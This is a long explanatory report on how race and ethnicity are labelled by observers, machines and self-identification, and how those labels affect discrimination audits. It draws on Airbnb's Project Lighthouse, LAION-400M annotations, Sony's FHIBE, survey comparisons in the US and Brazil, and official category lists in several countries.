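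A second file pairs the random numbers with first names and profile photographs. Airbnb encrypts it so that only an outside partner can open it. The partner's staff look at each name and photograph, write down the race they perceive, and return only the numbers and perceived races. Airbnb joins these to the blurred table.

If the partner labelled all five guests in a group white, anyone who knew that a guest was in the group would know her label, so the software changes a label at random in such groups. Airbnb deletes the tables after 30 days, and users can opt out.

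Basu and colleagues required people, not algorithms, to judge race. They thought face-based algorithms needed more scrutiny from civil rights and privacy groups, and they had found that software inferring race from surnames and addresses was too inaccurate. Project Lighthouse is therefore good evidence that measuring perceived race is workable, but it is no evidence that machines should judge race.

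According to Fortune (2022), Airbnb's first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) has the latest published figures, which compare booking success rates in 2021 and 2023. The booking success rate is the share of attempted bookings that go through, including those that don't need a host's approval. It rose from 91.4% to 94.8% for guests perceived as Black and from 94.1% to 96.2% for guests perceived as white, so the gap narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

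The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. In 2021, 8.6% of attempts by guests perceived as Black failed, compared with 5.9% for guests perceived as white, so failure was about 46% more likely. In 2023 the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%, and failure was still about 37% more likely. Much of the narrowing in the percentage-point gap came from failures becoming rarer for everybody.

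Airbnb credits several changes, including wider access to Instant Book, which lets guests book without a host's approval, and clearer reminders to hosts about pending requests. It published no comparison with hosts or guests whom the changes did not affect, so it is unclear how much the changes contributed. The gap also reflects more than prejudice, because Airbnb had earlier found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests with reviews are more likely to succeed in booking.

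One of Airbnb's own reforms creates another difficulty. Hosts now see a guest's photograph only once the booking is confirmed, so they decide on requests after seeing a first name but no face, while the partner sees both. If a Black guest is called Emily, the partner will probably label her Black, although the host may have assumed she was white. The label records how she would look to hosts who could see her, rather than the impression they now act on.

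### Auditing the images that train AI models

The same reasoning applies to the images used to train AI models. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, and developers have used it to train models like CLIP, which matches pictures with text. These models learn from how people look, and nobody could ask the people pictured how they identify.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in that dataset by machine. A detection program found about 277 million people, and 200 million remained after the researchers removed those who appeared too small to judge. To train a classifier, the researchers searched the captions for country names and other words linked to seven categories, and took a million cropped pictures for each. They then showed the pictures to three vision-language models and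 kept a label only if all three models' answers matched the caption. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but 2.7% of those for "Latino".

The strict rule applied only to these training examples. A classifier trained on them then labelled the 200 million people from the pictures alone, without captions. To check it, two people labelled 648 of the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore did about as well as another human observer would have, which is close to the most one can ask when measuring perception. Agreement this far below 1 also means that a different observer would have labelled many of the faces differently.

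Girrbach and colleagues say that nobody can create an objectively valid set of racial or ethnic categories. They took their list from earlier datasets to make results comparable, and describe their adjustments to it as subjective. These included moving Iran from the South Asian to the Middle Eastern keywords and removing Israel from the Middle Eastern ones.

The classifier marked more than half of the people "unclear". It labelled about 28% White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. The researchers then compared each group's share of the whole collection with its share of the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. The Middle Eastern share was 206% higher in the crime-related set, the Black share was 51% higher, and the White and East Asian shares were each 22% lower. Captions for people labelled Middle Eastern were also the most likely to be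 negative in tone.

Some of these results need caution. The list of crime words includes "battery" and "suspect", which have innocent uses, and a caption about an arrest may accompany a picture of a police officer or a victim. The classifier also used whole bodies, not just faces. If it recognised Middle Eastern people partly by headscarves or robes, it would tend to miss those wearing jeans in holiday photographs, and the people it found might come disproportionately from news photographs of conflict. That could partly explain the size of the Middle Eastern result.

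Girrbach and colleagues showed that the images are skewed by perceived race, but not how much of that skew is reproduced by models trained on them. For gender, differences in how often men and women appeared beside a word predicted 60–70% of the variation in bias in models trained on LAION-400M or similar data. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

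### Asking people instead

If machine labels are this uncertain, an auditor could ask people to describe themselves. Sony AI did so for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), presented in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025). The dataset contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Participants reported their own ancestry by world region and could choose more than one.

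According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony required the firms that collected the images to pay participants at least their country's minimum wage. Participants signed a consent form and can withdraw their pictures at any time, in which case Sony issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one. The objection that the people pictured have no say therefore applies far less to FHIBE than to LAION-400M, whose images came from the open web.

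Testing with FHIBE also revealed biases in models. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes models that got people's gender wrong because of their hairstyles, models that associated African ancestry with rural settings, and models that produced toxic language in response to some prompts about gender. Tests like these don't require guessing anyone's ethnicity, because the tester already has the participants' own answers.

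The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000. Neither figure includes the work of 25 Sony staff. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that it took three years. At about $30 each for the images alone, collecting 200 million, one for each person labelled in LAION-400M, would cost about $6 billion. An auditor would then have a different set of pictures, and would still learn nothing about the captions in LAION-400M.

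Consent also affects who takes part. Hutiri and Hoag report that Sony excluded children and residents of mainland China, four US states, and countries under US sanctions, and required participants to pass a short English test. People with lighter skin and older people are under-represented. Such a benchmark can show that a model treats some groups worse than others, but its participants are not a representative sample of the world's population.

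Sony forbids users of FHIBE to infer the participants' race or ethnicity, or to test biometric categorisation tools on the images. Xiang told AIhub that her team did not want anyone to train race classifiers on them. The ban protects the participants, but it also prevents researchers from using FHIBE to compare machine guesses with people's own accounts of their ancestry, for which it would be unusually well suited.

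FHIBE would not help Airbnb either, because Airbnb needs to know about its own guests. Airbnb could ask them, but some would decline to answer, and the answers would not reveal that a host had mistaken a guest's ethnicity, as when one took a Greek woman for an Arab.

### Skin-tone scales

An auditor can also record skin tone instead of ethnicity. FHIBE's participants chose the closest of six colour swatches, from very light to dark, matched to the Fitzpatrick types that dermatologists use to classify skin. They chose once for their natural skin tone and once for how it looked in the picture, which helps to separate skin tone from the effect of lighting.

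A photograph shows skin tone, if imperfectly, and measuring it does not require deciding who belongs to which ethnic group. Skin tone also suits some questions better than race does. If a camera or face detector works badly on dark skin, it will do so for dark-skinned people from both Senegal and southern India, and an auditor who sorts them into "Black" and "South Asian" could miss the common cause. A skin tone scale can also reveal worse treatment of darker people within a single group.

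But much ethnic discrimination does not follow skin tone. A Korean woman and a Polish woman may have the same skin tone, and a landlord prejudiced against Asians will not treat them alike. The largest disparity in LAION-400M would probably have been much harder to see on a six-step skin-tone scale, because many people labelled Middle Eastern have the same skin tone as people labelled White or Latino. An auditor who records only skin tone also misses the features, clothing and names from which observers infer someone's origins.

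### Labels that escape the statistics

The promise never to label individuals is hard to keep, because any total begins with a label on each person. Basu and colleagues examined how labels might leak from Project Lighthouse. A malicious Airbnb employee could alter the software to keep the link between random numbers and accounts. They thought this unlikely, but it would expose every guest in the data. They thought it much more likely that someone at the partner would match the profile photographs to public pictures of the same people.

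They worried about a ready-made list of thousands of guests. They did not try to protect guests against an attacker targeting a few people, since anyone can look at a few profile photographs and guess. They also noted that a leaked label can harm someone even if it is wrong.

The LAION-400M labels carry a greater risk of this kind. Girrbach and colleagues share the race labels and the classifier only with people who ask and accept their terms, which exclude surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling. But the labels have no 30-day limit like Airbnb's, and anyone who obtains the classifier can use it to label an individual in a new photograph. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes by purpose, exempting the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets from its ban on inferring race from biometric data.

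A chatbot that reported only totals would have a related problem. Suppose a user uploads 100 photographs of strangers and learns that 12 look Middle Eastern. The user then uploads the same 100 with a photograph of the woman from the bus stop added. If the total is now 13, the user knows that the chatbot classified her as Middle Eastern, which it was supposed to withhold. Requiring a minimum number of pictures would not prevent this. Changing the totals slightly at random would help, as Airbnb's random changes to labels do, but would make them less accurate.

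### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose hosts turn away 10% of the guests they see as Black and 4% of those they see as white, a true gap of 6 percentage points. Each group has 1,000 guests, and a human or machine labeller mislabels 100 guests in each at random.

The 1,000 guests labelled Black now include 900 whom hosts see as Black, 90 of whom are turned away, and 100 whom hosts see as white, 4 of whom are turned away. That makes 94 refusals, or 9.4%. Among the 1,000 guests labelled white, hosts turn away 36 whom they see as white and 10 whom they see as Black, or 4.6%. The measured gap is 4.8 points, a fifth smaller than the actual gap of 6 points, although hosts behaved as before.

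The loss is much greater when one group is small. If 100 guests are Black and 1,900 are white, and the labeller again gets 10% of each group wrong, it correctly marks 90 guests as Black but also marks 190 white guests as Black.

| Case | Refused, labelled Black | Refused, labelled white | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 10.0% | 4.0% | 6.0 points |
| 10% wrong, 1,000 guests in each group | 9.4% | 4.6% | 4.8 points |
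| 10% wrong, 100 Black and 1,900 white guests | 5.9% | 4.0% | 1.9 points |

A label's positive predictive value is the share of people given that label to whom it truly applies. In general, the measured gap is the true gap times a multiplier, which is the sum of the two labels' positive predictive values, minus one. In the second case, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so a true gap of 6 is measured as 4.8. In the third, only 32% of the guests labelled Black are Black, and the multiplier falls to about 0.32.

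The same arithmetic supports using perceived ethnicity rather than self-identification. If one guest in ten identifies differently from how hosts see them, self-identified labels have a 10% error rate for measuring hosts' behaviour.

Anonymising the data has a similar effect. In a simulation with 400,000 booking requests, Basu and colleagues modelled a reform that narrowed the gap by one point. Their method understated the improvement by an average of 3.4% when groups had at least five guests and 11.3% when they had at least 100. The simulation left out the mistakes people make when judging race from photographs, so the understatement is probably larger in practice.

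The rule assumes that wrong labels are unrelated to how people were treated. When they are related, the measured gap can grow instead, as it might in LAION-400M if the classifier mostly recognised Middle Eastern people in pictures of conflict. Error rates can also change over time. If Airbnb's partner had labelled guests less reliably in 2023 than in 2021, the measured gap would have narrowed even if hosts had behaved the same way. There is no sign that this happened, but Airbnb's update doesn't include the error rates needed to check.

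An auditor who knew the error rates could correct for them by dividing the measured gap of 4.8 by 0.8 to get 6. Measuring those rates would require a sample of guests whose hosts had recorded each guest's perceived race, and hosts who discriminate are unlikely to record it honestly. A practical substitute is to have several people label each guest and see how often they disagree. Basu and colleagues were developing a way to test how the number of labellers affects accuracy.

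## How often observers and self-identification disagree

The 10% error rate in those calculations was an assumption. Demographers have measured real rates, mostly in the United States and Brazil, by comparing how observers classify people with how those people identify themselves. In the American studies, the two usually match for 90 to 95% of people. They match for about 98% of people who call themselves White, but for fewer than 40% in some smaller groups.

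### Interviewers who rated their own certainty

Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, used to record a respondent's race by looking, and asked only if they were in doubt. *Measuring Race by Observation and Self-Identification* (Smith, 1997) describes a different procedure that the survey tried on half of its sample in 1996. The interviewer first recorded the respondent as White, Black or Other without asking, and rated their certainty on a scale from "no doubt in my mind" to "completely unsure". The interviewer then asked, "What race do you consider yourself?" If the answer differed from the interviewer's judgment, the interviewer wrote down why.

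The interviewer's record of race differed from the respondent's own answer for 5.5% of respondents. This figure includes missing answers, keying mistakes, people who refused to choose a race, and differences only in wording. Interviewers and respondents actually gave different races in 3.3% of cases.

| How sure the interviewer was | Share of respondents | Mismatch rate | Mismatches per 1,000 respondents |
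|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 94.6% | 3.7% | 35 |
| Some doubt, but pretty sure | 4.4% | 24.2% | 11 |
| A lot of doubt, or completely unsure | 0.9% | 38.5% | 3 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Its total, 49 per 1,000 or 4.9%, is the mismatch rate excluding missing answers. About seven in ten of those mismatches (35 of 49) came from interviewers who had no doubt.

Mismatches were more than six times as common when interviewers had some doubt as when they had none. But if interviewers had recorded race only when certain, they would have skipped about 5% of respondents and lowered the mismatch rate only from 4.9% to 3.7%. A chatbot that named an ethnicity only when it was confident would also still produce most of its mismatches if its confidence worked like an interviewer's.

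The rate of disagreement also depended heavily on ancestry. Among people who named a single, non-Hispanic ancestry, 4.8% gave a different race from the interviewer's, compared with 35.5% of Hispanic people who named a single ancestry. Smith attributes 61% of the disagreements to the classification of Hispanics.

The interviewers' notes show that many of these disagreements were not about how somebody looked. One interviewer wrote, "Hispanic is not a race and yet he says it is." The interviewer and the respondent could have agreed about his skin colour and his family's origins and still given different answers, because they disagreed about what counts as a race.

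In another 16% of the mismatches, respondents rejected racial classification, and several gave their race as "human". About 4% involved people such as Kurds and Iranians, whom Smith places near the dividing line between White and Asian. The woman at the bus stop might be such a case. She and an interviewer who took her for Middle Eastern could each reasonably have written either "White" or "Other". By contrast, after Smith excluded keying mistakes, only one person in the experiment was classified as Black by one method and White by the other.

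The survey repeated the comparison in 2000 with two versions of the question. Smith (2001), in *Aspects of Measuring Race*, reports that the interviewer's label matched the respondent's answer 95% of the time with the US census question and 92% of the time with the survey's own. Even when interviewers had no doubt, agreement again varied by group. The census answer matched for at least 97% of the people they had labelled White or Black, but for only 65% of those they had labelled Other.

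### Why the averages look so good

Larger studies also found high agreement overall. The US Department of Veterans Affairs relied on clerks and clinicians to record patients' race by observation until 2003, when it began asking patients. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, compared old and new records for 966,152 people and found that the two agreed for 95.1%.

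Staff records matched self-identification for 97.6% of veterans who called themselves White and 94.0% of those who called themselves African American. These two groups made up 94% of the people compared. The records matched for 26.6% of Hispanic Black veterans, nearly half of whom staff had recorded as Hispanic White. Staff had also recorded 58% of American Indians and Alaska Natives as White. If the six groups in the old records had been the same size, overall agreement would have been about 61%.

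Staff labels for small groups could also be unreliable when they were used. Only 48% of the patients whom staff recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native described themselves that way, and 41% called themselves White. The label "Asian or Pacific Islander" was more reliable, matching self-identification for 87% of the patients who received it, although staff missed about two-thirds of the people in that group.

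These records have some weaknesses as evidence about perception. Sohn and colleagues had to leave out 7,347 people who gave more than one race, because the old records had no category for them. The records probably also contain many clerical errors, such as wrongly ticked boxes and copied mistakes. Nearly 18,000 veterans, or 1.8%, were listed as Black in one record and White in the other, whereas the interviewers in 1996 produced a single genuine case. Staff are unlikely to have perceived so many Black patients as White, or the reverse.

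Jones, Truman and colleagues (2008), in *Using "Socially Assigned Race" to Probe White Advantages in Health Status*, analysed a telephone survey that asked 34,775 adults in seven US states and the District of Columbia, "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" No observer took part, so the answers measure reflected race, which is how people believe others classify them. Lu and colleagues nevertheless cite the answers as evidence about observers.

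If a household does not respond to the US census, a census worker may ask a neighbour, landlord or building manager to answer for it. *An outside view* (Porter, Liebler and Noon, 2015) compared answers from the 2000 and 2010 censuses for 3.7 million people for whom such a proxy answered one census and the household answered the other. The two answers matched on race and Hispanic origin for 90% of them.

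| How people identify | Staff recorded the same (Sohn and colleagues) | Proxy reported the same (Porter and colleagues) | People said others see them the same way (Jones and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97.6% | 98% | 98.4% |
| Black | 94.0% | 94% | 96.3% |
| Hispanic, of any race | 86.0% | 86% | 63.0% |
| Asian | 35.3%, with Pacific Islanders | 88% | 77.0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 31.8% | 62% | 35.9% |
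| Pacific Islander | counted with Asian | 62% | 35.1%, from 34 people |

All three studies found high agreement for White and Black people and much lower agreement for American Indians. Agreement for Asian people ranged from 35% to 88%, so no single study's figure can be taken as the rate at which observers recognise them. Staff at veterans' hospitals recorded 47% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients as White, which may reflect how hospitals filled in forms more than how the patients looked.

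Proxies did worst with people of mixed background. Only 36% of people whose households called them Black and White matched, even though Porter and colleagues counted any combination of races as correct. Proxies described another 35% as Black alone and 23% as White alone. Among people whose households called them American Indian and White, 8% matched and proxies called 78% White. Proxies were also more likely to describe children than adults as multiracial, whether or not the household had done so. A chatbot that offers only single categories cannot give people who identify as multiracial the answer they would give themselves.

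### Names and acquaintance

All the proxies in Porter and colleagues' data knew the person's first and last name. They note that surnames may have helped proxies recognise Asian and Hispanic people. They also found that when a proxy's answer differed from the household's, it often fitted the neighbourhood's racial make-up. A user who uploads a stranger's photograph usually supplies neither a name nor an address.

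Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011), in *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, studied which cues observers use to judge race. They used the records of 1,919 patients of an orthodontist in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which included names, addresses, and front and side photographs of the face. At least two observers judged each patient's race from the same record and marked the cues that influenced them. The eight observers were all students or staff in a university anthropology department, and seven identified as European American.

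For Asian and Hispanic patients, observers agreed most often on the name as a cue. Edgar and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, where a figure above 1 means that the two observers tended to mark the cue together. The ratio for names was 7.2 for Asian patients and 6.3 for Hispanic patients. The ratio for skin colour was above 1 only for European Americans, at 3.8. For African American patients, the observers tended to agree on facial features and hair. The observers apparently associated light skin with one group but thought darker skin could indicate any of several.

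Even with names and addresses, the observers sometimes disagreed with each other. Among patients for whom both picked a single race, when one observer chose European American, the other did too 94% of the time. The figure was 96% for African American and 75% for Native American. When one chose Native American and the other disagreed, the other mostly chose Hispanic. When at least one observer picked several races, agreement fell to 66%.

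The records did not include the patients' own answers, so this study cannot show whether the observers were right. Two observers may both classify a patient as Hispanic because of a Spanish surname, but Edgar and colleagues point out that many Filipinos have Spanish surnames and identify as Asian.

Even people who know somebody very well can disagree with how he identifies himself. *If You Don't Know Me by Now…* (Whitehead, Farrell and Bratter, 2021) used a US survey that had asked 3,467 fathers for their race and Hispanic origin and had asked their children's mothers the same question about them. About 14% of the mothers gave a different answer from the father's. In many of these cases, one or both parents described the father as Hispanic, and mothers who disagreed tended to give him their own race. This rate is higher than the one for neighbours, but the families surveyed were not typical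 of the country, so it doesn't mean that partners know less. The mothers already knew what the men looked like, so better pictures would not have brought their answers into line.

### The same person, seen differently

In Brazil, observers' labels vary with a person's education or income, so they do not depend only on the person's face. The Brazilian census asks people for their colour and offers white, brown and black among the answers. *Racial Ambiguity Among the Brazilian Population* (Telles, 2001) used a 1995 survey of about 5,000 people in Brazilian towns and cities. Interviewers classified each person before asking any questions, without the respondents' knowledge. Their classifications matched people's own in 79% of cases, and in 88% of cases where people called themselves white. Only 58.5% of the people interviewers classified as black called themselves black.

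Telles then estimated how agreement varied with education and place. In a city like Salvador, where about a fifth of people were white, interviewers agreed with 65% of the least educated people who called themselves white and with 92% of the most educated. In a city like São Paulo, which was about 70% white, the figures were about 85% and more than 95%.

Interviewers agreed with only about 20% of the highly educated women who called themselves black, compared with about 40% of such women with the least education. Telles suggests that interviewers may have avoided the word "black" for women of high status because it had negative connotations and they did not want to offend. If so, their labels partly reflected politeness as well as what they saw.

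Other surveys in the region also found more disagreement than is usual in the United States. Lu and colleagues cite agreement of 75% in the Brazilian Social Survey and 61% in a project covering several Latin American countries. Some of the disagreement comes from the words people can choose from. When that project asked Brazilians to state their colour or race in their own words, 6% said "negro", a Portuguese word for black (Telles, 2017, *Multiple measures of ethnoracial classification in Latin America*). Interviewers using the census words for black and brown classified nearly 60% of people as one or the other.

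The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth interviewed thousands of young Americans repeatedly from 1979, and for nearly two decades its interviewers recorded each person's race. Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, found that changes in some people's recorded race followed changes in their social position. Self-identification showed similar patterns. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that about 6% of people changed category from one year to the next, and Saperstein told the radio station KCUR (2014) that 20% changed at least once.

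A rate of 6% a year for almost 20 years averages roughly one change per person. If only a fifth of people's classifications ever changed, those must have changed about five times each. So interviewers seem to have repeatedly changed how they classified a minority of people and classified everyone else consistently.

That fits one of the main criticisms of the study. In a reply summarised by the Russell Sage Foundation, Alba and co-authors argue that most of the fluidity is among Hispanic and mixed-race people, and that there is very little among other White and Black people.

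A second criticism is that simple recording mistakes could produce the link with social position. Suppose an interviewer accidentally enters "Black" for a White man, and the next interviewer enters "White". White men are better off on average, so in the data a fairly well-off Black man seems to have become White. Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* describes a debate over this point among sociologists, with Saperstein and Penner on one side and Kramer, DeFina and Hannon on the other. Saperstein and Penner defended their result in *Still Searching for a True Race?* and questioned whether it helps to assume that each person has one fixed race.

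Interviewers' classifications changed for only a fifth of people, which random mistakes alone would not explain. If mistakes were equally likely for everyone, changes at a rate of 6% a year would have affected over 40% of people at some point. But interviewers may make more mistakes about people who are hard to classify, so this pattern does not show whether social position has an effect of its own.

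Experimental evidence supports an effect of social status cues on how observers classify race. *Looking the Part*, a 2011 study co-authored by Saperstein and Penner, had people categorise faces by race while varying those cues. Stereotypes prompted by the cues influenced the category people chose, and the influence grew as the face became more ambiguous. Observers might therefore classify a woman with an ambiguous face differently depending on her coat or bag.

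### Judging from a photograph alone

An interviewer in someone's home hears the person's voice and accent, sees how they live and may meet their family, while a photograph shows much less. This may not matter much for people who identify as White or Black. Porter and colleagues include a 2010 study by Herman, in which college students judged people's race from yearbook pictures, among the studies that found 97 to 99% agreement for those two groups. Herman found relatively low agreement for American Indians, Asians, Middle Easterners, Hispanics, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people. In another study, where the proxy knew people's names, its classification of Asian people matched their self-identification 88% of the time. Names probably explain part of the difference, though the two studies differ in other ways.

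*Estimating Genetic Ancestry Proportions from Faces* also used photographs, but compared observers' estimates with the ancestry shown by the pictured people's DNA. Native American observers made larger errors on average than White or Hispanic ones. When the researchers removed the photographs of four people whose families came from South America, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. A group's average accuracy can therefore depend on a few faces. The study does not measure agreement with self-identification, because DNA doesn't show how a person identifies.

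The two people who checked Girrbach and colleagues' labels had only web images, and their kappa was 0.654. Edgar and colleagues' observers had names and addresses as well as clear portraits, and their kappas were between 0.85 and 0.98, depending on the group. The comparison is loose because the studies used different categories and calculated kappa differently. Many web images are also small or badly lit, but so are some of the pictures that chatbot users upload.

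How often observers disagree with each other sets a minimum for how often they disagree with the people pictured. Suppose two annotators disagree about 30 of 100 photographs, and each person pictured would give one answer from the same list. At most one annotator can match the person in each of those 30 cases, so at least 30 of the 200 judgments, or 15%, must differ from the person's own answer. The real rate could be much higher, because annotators who agree with each other may both differ from the person pictured.

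The survey averages probably also underestimate disagreement, because sighted users are more likely to ask a chatbot about people whose ethnicity they can't tell at a glance. If half of the photographs resembled the 1996 cases in which interviewers had no doubt, and half those in which they had some, the mismatch rate would be about 14%, nearly three times the survey's 4.9%. This illustration uses three very broad categories, and telling whether someone is Lebanese or Greek would be harder. Blind users have no reason to favour difficult faces, so the survey averages may describe their questions better.

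### Mistakes and real differences

A single mismatch rate combines different kinds of disagreement. Some mismatches are mistakes, such as a clerk's typing error. In others, the observer lacks a relevant fact, such as that the respondent's grandmother was Navajo. Both reports can also be correct, when the observer describes how the person looks to them and the person describes how she thinks of herself.

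To judge who was right when interviewers and respondents in the 2000 survey disagreed about race, Smith looked at everything else the survey recorded about the person, including ancestry, family name, religion, the race of others in the household and where the person had lived at 16. Where the interviewer's label differed from the person's first answer to the census question, the person had both backgrounds in 56.5% of cases, so neither answer was wrong. The respondent's answer appeared correct in 23.2% and the interviewer's in 14.5%, and the evidence was too thin to judge the rest. When Smith compared the interviewer's label with the answer to the survey's own question, the respondent was right about twice as often as the interviewer.

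Smith was in effect checking both answers against ancestry, the third question that a request about ethnicity can contain. By that standard, an interviewer could be judged to know a person's race better than the person does. Someone who told the interviewer that he was born White but considered himself Native American would fail the check, even though he had described his self-identification accurately.

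Self-identification can also change. Lu and colleagues report that about 9.8 million people, 6.1% of those in a study of linked US census records, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey of American teenagers in the mid-1990s, 12% gave a different race at home than at school. Some of the proxies whom Porter and colleagues counted as mismatched may therefore have been right about how the person identified that year. One member of a household usually fills in the census form for everybody, so some census answers counted as self-identification come from a relative.

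How others see a person is also linked to health. In the telephone survey, American Indians who said others took them for White were 15.4 percentage points more likely to report very good or excellent health than those who said others took them for American Indian, after adjustment for age, education and language. The corresponding gap for Hispanic people was 8.7 points. *Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage*, a New Zealand study, notes that researchers found no such advantage in data from Michigan and Wisconsin, so it may not hold everywhere.

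Reported discrimination in healthcare varied with both how people identified and how others saw them. *Socially-Assigned Race, Healthcare Discrimination and Preventive Healthcare Services* found that Americans who identified with a minority but said others saw them as White reported less discrimination than those whom others saw as members of a minority. They still reported more than people who were White on both counts, so recording only one of the two answers would have missed part of the pattern.

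In a New Zealand health survey from 2006 and 2007, about one in four Māori respondents (771 of 3,160) said that others classified them only as European, according to *The relationship between socially-assigned ethnicity, health and experience of racial discrimination*.

Telles, like Airbnb, prefers classification by others for measuring discrimination, but an observer's label can be misleading even there. Telles and Lim, in *Does It Matter Who Answers the Race Question?*, found that, after allowing for differences such as education, white Brazilians earned 26% more than brown Brazilians when interviewers classified people and 17% more when people classified themselves. Employers may treat people according to how they look, in which case interviewers' labels capture more of the discrimination. Interviewers may also tend to see well-off people as white, which would put some high earners in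 the white group because they earn more. The Brazilian evidence on education suggests that this second effect explains at least part of the larger gap.

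## Whose categories a system would use

In most of those surveys, the observer and the person observed chose from the same list. A chatbot has no list until someone gives it one, and the choice of list can change its answer even when everyone agrees about a person's appearance and family background. Suppose the user knows that both parents of the woman at the bus stop are Lebanese, and asks which ethnic group that puts her in. Official lists would classify her in at least four different ways, and some have no category for her.

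### One Lebanese family on several official lists

The US government has changed how it classifies people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa. When the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) drew up the federal list in 1977, it included four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). OMB's definition of White included people with origins in North Africa and the Middle East, so a Lebanese American was classified as White, and this didn't change when OMB revised the list in 1997. In March 2024, OMB removed the region from its definition of White and added a seventh category, Middle Eastern or North African, with Lebanese as the first example (OMB, 2024).

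OMB's new Middle Eastern category includes Israelis, whereas Girrbach and colleagues left Israel out of their Middle Eastern keywords when they labelled LAION-400M. OMB lists Somalis under Black and Afghans under Asian. Some members of the public wanted the new category to include Armenians, but OMB declined, citing a 2015 Census Bureau experiment with a sample of 1.2 million homes. In that experiment, 90.8% of Armenian respondents ticked White when the form had no Middle Eastern box. When it had one, 79.0% ticked White and 12.6% chose the new box. OMB also turned down requests for a Mediterranean or Italian category, so a chatbot that calls someone "Mediterranean-looking" is using a category that appears on no federal form.

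Lebanese Americans may well want the new Middle Eastern and North African category. Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022) found in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived, nor perceive themselves, to be White* that most participants from the region chose this category when it was offered, either alone or with White. White participants with no Middle Eastern background also treated Middle Eastern ancestry, names and religion as signs that a person was Middle Eastern rather than White.

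The 2024 list is official, but most federal surveys don't use it yet and may never. In September 2025 OMB (2025) confirmed that the revision was still in effect but postponed two deadlines, including the 2029 deadline for agencies to comply. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that this deadline had moved by six months and that the official Mark Calabria had confirmed that the administration might not use the new categories. In March 2026 OMB (2026) gave agencies another year to submit their plans. In May the Census Bureau decided to keep the 1997 categories for the 2027 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026).

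A developer who told a system to use "the US federal categories" in December 2026 would therefore have to say which ones. The difference affects millions of people. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian (2026) estimates that the group included 3.1 million Americans in 2024, counting only people who report such an ancestry, or 5.2 million if race, birthplace, language and family relationships are also used.

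In Brazil, the same woman would probably be counted as white. IBGE, the national statistics office, offers five answers to its question about "colour or race": branca (white), preta (black), parda (brown or mixed), amarela (literally "yellow") and indígena (Indigenous). Amarela is for people of Japanese, Chinese, Korean or other East Asian origin (IHU Unisinos, 2024). There is no category for Arabs, and many Brazilians of Lebanese descent choose branca. She could also choose parda, because IBGE accepts that respondents may go by family origin, skin colour, physical features or community, and that they may understand the five words differently.

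In London, a woman with two Lebanese parents might tick either "Arab" or "Any other White background" on the census. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered 19 boxes under five headings, with "Arab", added in 2011, under "Other ethnic group". She might prefer the White box if her parents were Armenians from Beirut, or Lebanese Christians who don't think of themselves as Arabs.

China's government recognises 56 ethnic groups. In the 1950s, state ethnographers reduced several hundred names that people had given to census takers to a few dozen groups, considering language, territory, economic life and culture. The government added the last group, the Jino, in 1979. A Chinese citizen has one group on her identity card, and a child of parents from two groups takes one of them. If a foreigner whose ethnic group is not among the 56 becomes a citizen, officials record her own group and note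 that she is naturalised.

France has no official list. Its 1978 data protection law forbids collecting data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier to collect such data for research on diversity and discrimination. French statisticians mostly use nationality and birthplace instead, and since 2025 the census form has also asked where people's parents were born. They could record that the woman was born in Lyon to parents born in Beirut. These data are much less useful for a Black woman whose family has been French for generations, because she and her parents may have been born in the same places as her white neighbours and their parents.

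| Official list | Two Lebanese parents | One Black and one White parent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1977 | White | One category, according to how her community saw her |
| United States, 1997 | White | Black and White |
| United States, 2024 | Middle Eastern or North African | Black and White |
| Brazil | Probably branca | Often parda, but preta and branca are also open to her |
| England and Wales, 2021 | Arab | White and Black Caribbean, or White and Black African |
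| China | No matching group | No matching group |
| France | Parents' birthplaces only | Parents' birthplaces only |

Computer vision datasets use still other categories. FairFace has a "Middle Eastern" group, while FHIBE records ancestry by world region and places Lebanon in Western Asia.

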